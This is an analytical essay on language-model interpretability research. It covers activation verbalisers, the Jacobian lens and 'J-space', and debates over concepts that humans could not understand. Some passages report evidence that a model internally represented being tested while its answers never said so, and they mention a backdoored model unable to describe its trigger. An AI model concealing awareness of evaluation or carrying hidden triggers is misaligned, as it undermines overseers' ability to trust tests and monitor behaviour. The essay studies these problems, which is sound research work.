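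The researchers also examined whether descriptions can show that a model represents its situation as a test when its answers don't mention this. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten, the answers never mentioned one. The descriptions mentioned tests more often when the researchers added a direction for being tested to the activations, and less often when they subtracted it. Rewriting the questions to look more natural also tended to reduce these mentions. These are the kind of separate predictions Nagel wanted for a bridge principle, but they support only comparisons between conditions, so a 20% rate of mentions does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

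Interventions gave more mixed results. Opus 4.6 rhymed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of an activation from before that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new line ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on an older model at a different layer.

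In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. This is better evidence that the ordinary meaning of the text matters, because the edited word doesn't name the answer. But the reconstructor is a language model with its own representations of rabbits and penalties, so it could supply a direction that changes the output even if the verbaliser had misdescribed the original activation.

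### A direction for every word

The second method measures what an activation makes a model likely to output. A transformer keeps a vector for each token of its text, and every layer adds to that vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every possible next token a score. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to vectors from earlier layers, as if they came from the last layer.

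Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for what the remaining layers do. They calculate how a small change to the activation *h* at one token would change the final vector *h*′ at that token and at later ones, then average over many tokens and 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*.

The matrix *J* stands in for all the remaining layers. Multiplying an activation by *J*, and the result by the vocabulary table, gives each token a score. This method is called the Jacobian lens because *J* is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives.

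Suppose the activation is (1, 3) and the table's rows for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The logit lens scores "ant" higher, 3 to 1. If the remaining layers on average double the first number and then swap the two, *Jh* is (3, 2), and the Jacobian lens scores "spider" higher, 3 to 2.

The averaging separates an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effect in one context. A high score for "spider" means that activations like this one tend to make the word more likely at some point, even if the model never says it in this text.

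Each token has its own direction, and there are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these directions could probably reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the activations one can build by adding up a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The limit is somewhat arbitrary and varies between experiments.

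### Unspoken words in reasoning

Directions chosen for their effect on words can be expected to affect what a model says. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model also reasons with them, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activation's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and changed nothing else, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps made the predicted answer the model's first choice 70% of the time.

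To rule out the possibility that the "spider" direction simply contained the answer "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, as expected if the model uses the concept to work out the answer.

They then found a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. Only about 10% to 15% of the variance of such a direction lay in the J-space. Swapping that part gave the predicted answer in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space. So a small part of the representation had most of the effect on this kind of reasoning.

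Another experiment tested several inferences at once. When the researchers replaced France with China in the model's internal states, the model answered three prompts with China's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words, which the lens barely detected even without a replacement. Unlike the tests of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the successful replacements are evidence that a single structure can support several of the inferences that belong to a concept.

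But the concept may be only partly in the J-space. Given a passage in Spanish, the model could name the language and a famous author who wrote in it, García Márquez. When the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French", it answered "French" and "Victor Hugo", but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model's ability to write Spanish therefore does not depend on the direction it uses to name the language it is reading.

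Removing the ten most active directions at each token, across a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy to almost zero on problems with an unstated step. It had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions and judgements of sentiment. Accuracy on mathematical problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, removal brought Sonnet 4.5 well below a smaller model, so Anthropic's summary of this work is too broad when it lists recalling simple facts among the things a model can do without the J-space.

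Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace. In this neuroscientific theory, the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and we can decide which concepts the directions encode without the comparison.

### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space behaves this way only in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. In those layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Variance measures how much the activations change, so this does not mean that 90% of the model's concepts are outside the J-space, or that what is outside is nine times as important.

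The model can use some ordinary human concepts, such as *adjective* and *46 characters*, without putting them in the J-space. When a passage called for an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only if the researchers asked which part of speech came next. In another test, the model wrapped its lines at about the right length without any number appearing in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. The lens also has no direction of its own for a concept whose name takes several tokens, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

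Natural language autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variance, which suggests that text can convey more than the J-space holds. That range and the J-space percentage come from different models and calculations, so the difference between them is meaningless. The unrecovered part might be noise, details that don't fit into 500 tokens, or things that a longer training run would capture, since the score was still rising steadily with the logarithm of training time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also speculate that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger. A researcher who found the trigger by another method could still describe it in plain English, so a model's inability to express something does not show that people lack the concept.

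### The argument for concepts without a human counterpart

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that researchers should look for a stronger kind of failure, in which a model represents and uses distinctions that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts. They call these distinctions "xeno-representations" and do not claim to know that any exist.

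Researchers can identify a structure in a model without being able to interpret it. Identifying it means they can find it again, measure it and change it with predictable effects, while interpreting it means they can say what distinction it encodes. Schut and colleagues, for example, located vectors in AlphaZero and used them to select positions before anyone could describe them.

Much of the evidence that models mostly use familiar concepts comes from concept-first methods, which start from concepts people already have and cannot find any others. Methods that start from the model's structure are less restricted, but researchers usually judge their results by whether people can label them. Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of alien life in such a large universe. If researchers have mainly used methods that detect familiar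 concepts, finding few unfamiliar ones is weak evidence that few exist.

This criticism is sound and applies to both 2026 methods, since the Jacobian lens assigns every direction to a token by definition and a verbaliser can only write text. But while the selection bias removes one reason to think unfamiliar concepts are rare, it isn't evidence that they are common.

### More properties than descriptions

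The argument's last step is a mathematical proof that, if a network has infinitely many internal states, some properties of those states have no finite description. Any set of states counts as a property, shared by exactly the states in the set. A description is a finite string of symbols, so one could list all possible descriptions as *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on. Because there are infinitely many states, each description can be paired with a different state, *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃ and so on. The paired states whose own descriptions do not apply to them form a set, which is therefore a property. This property differs from the one each description expresses in at least the state paired with that description, so no description on the list expresses it.

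Real networks have finitely many states because computers round numbers, so the argument becomes one about the length of descriptions. Ten neurons, each either on or off, have 1,024 possible states and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, roughly 10³⁰⁸. An alphabet of 100 characters allows only about 10²⁰⁰ texts of up to 100 characters, so nearly all the properties of this tiny network have no description that short.

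However, almost all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that no network would use. For example, if temperature varies continuously, there are more sets of temperatures than finite descriptions, but a thermostat only distinguishes temperatures above its setting from those below it. Pierucci and colleagues accept this limit. They distinguish properties from representations, which must play a stable part in the model's computation, and say it is an empirical question whether trained models have any representations beyond human concepts.

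The infinite version of the argument is even less relevant than this concession suggests. Pierucci and colleagues count "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold *t*" as a finite description. By that standard, every distinction that a real network computes has a finite description, since the network's weights and a rule for reading its activations are a finite text. If researchers can identify a structure, their procedure is a finite description of it. They therefore could not find a xeno-representation that lacks one.

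A distinction the model makes may still have a long technical description but no short one that people can understand. This is a reasonable worry for a network with billions of weights. The number of properties is not evidence for it, because that number would be the same if every concept in the network were familiar.

### Reasons to expect that people can understand

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's opposing conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. The conjecture is attractive given their wider account of explanation, in which a network can handle new inputs only if it has learned regularities in its training data that come from the world. Regularities make shorter descriptions possible. For a pendulum, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of measurements. On this view, a network that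 generalises already contains an implicit explanation, which researchers need to extract.

The principle doesn't cover what a network has memorised. It also doesn't follow from the premise that networks compress regularities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own example is a zip file, which compresses a document, but reading it doesn't obviously help anyone understand the document. Their argument that mechanistic interpretability needs the principle may explain why researchers adopt it, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true.

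Explanatory Optimism also does not require people to have the concept already. Ayonrinde has separately proposed ways to teach people machine concepts, and Hewitt and colleagues would give such concepts new names. Whether Explanatory Optimism conflicts with Pierucci and colleagues' view depends on what they mean by a concept "available" to people. If they mean a concept that somebody already has, the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 were xeno-representations until researchers described them, and optimists can agree that there are others. If they mean a concept that people could ever learn, the two views contradict each other, and those detectors were never xeno-representations.

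Optimists can also point to how language models are trained. Models learn mainly from text that people wrote, and developers then train them further on human instructions and preferences. Human categories are among the most useful regularities in such data, so we should expect models to encode many of them. Pierucci and colleagues agree, but point out that a model may also form intermediate distinctions that help it predict text and have no natural human interpretation. People's writing also contains patterns that the writers never noticed. For example, most English speakers say "big red ball" rather than "red big ball" but can't state the rule. Linguists can state it, though, so people may still be able to understand patterns that writers don't notice.

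### Models that resemble each other

Some researchers hope that models and people will converge on the same concepts because both learn from the same world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Studies of this kind compare which inputs two models represent as similar, because the individual neurons of different models do not correspond to each other.

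Pierucci and colleagues report that Gröger, Wen and Brbić have since recalibrated these comparisons to allow for the size of the models. They found much weaker evidence that the overall arrangements converge, but the models still matched in which inputs they placed close together. Two models might both place *violin* next to *cello* and *wolf* next to *dog*, but differ in how far the instruments are from the animals. Gröger and colleagues call the more modest claim, that models converge on which inputs are close neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

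Even complete convergence between models would not show that their concepts match human ones. The models could share a distinction that people don't make, especially if they have similar designs and training data. This happens with image classifiers, where adversarial images made for one network often fool others. Two systems can also agree about which inputs are similar, which is what the comparison measures, while drawing the boundary of a concept in different places.

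Convergence between networks would be more relevant if the comparison included people. Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothesis that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match responses in the human brain. Evidence for it would suggest that the shared features are less alien, but they might still not be human concepts, because much of what the brain encodes never becomes a concept that people can use and communicate.

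### What would count as an untranslatable representation

Pierucci and colleagues set three conditions for a candidate. Researchers must be able to find the structure reliably in different contexts. Changing it must affect the model's computation or behaviour in a specific way, compared with random changes of the same size. Attempts to interpret it must give weak or unstable results while the structure stays stable. They add that researchers should fix their predictions about interventions after the exploratory stage and test them on new data, because anyone who searches through enough structures and effects will find some striking pairs.

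These conditions are too easy to meet. Suppose a model has one direction for *French* and another for *bridge*. A direction halfway between them would be easy to find again, and adding it would reliably produce more text about France and about bridges. Interpreters would label it differently, because some of the texts that activated it most would be about wine and others about engineering. It would meet all three conditions, although it is only a mixture of two familiar concepts. A program's loop counter would also meet them if the interpreters looked only at inputs.

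A convincing experiment would therefore need to show that the structure does not break down into parts people can describe, and that studying its effects does not reveal its meaning. It would also need a positive control, in which the same interpreters try to recover a complicated but familiar concept that researchers deliberately trained into a model. If they could not, their failure to interpret the unknown structure would be better evidence of a limit in their methods than of a concept humans lack.

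The last stage could adapt the procedure that Schut and colleagues used with AlphaZero. Researchers would show people many examples of the structure being active and inactive, then ask them to predict when it would be active in new cases and what changing it would do. They would also train another network on the same examples. If the network learned the distinction easily but trained experts still did no better than chance after long practice, that would be good evidence that those experts could not learn it. It would not prove that nobody ever will, since someone might later find a better way to explain it. If the experts succeeded, they would have gained a new human concept.

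Pierucci and colleagues report no representation that passes such a test. They give hypothetical examples, such as a single feature that responds to a broken promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music and an exception to a legal rule. A reader can guess at a common theme, a reversed expectation, and Pierucci and colleagues grant that this would be at least a partial interpretation. The AlphaZero experiment came closer to the right design because another network learned the concepts first, but four puzzles per concept are far too few to distinguish a concept that people cannot learn from one they had not learned yet.
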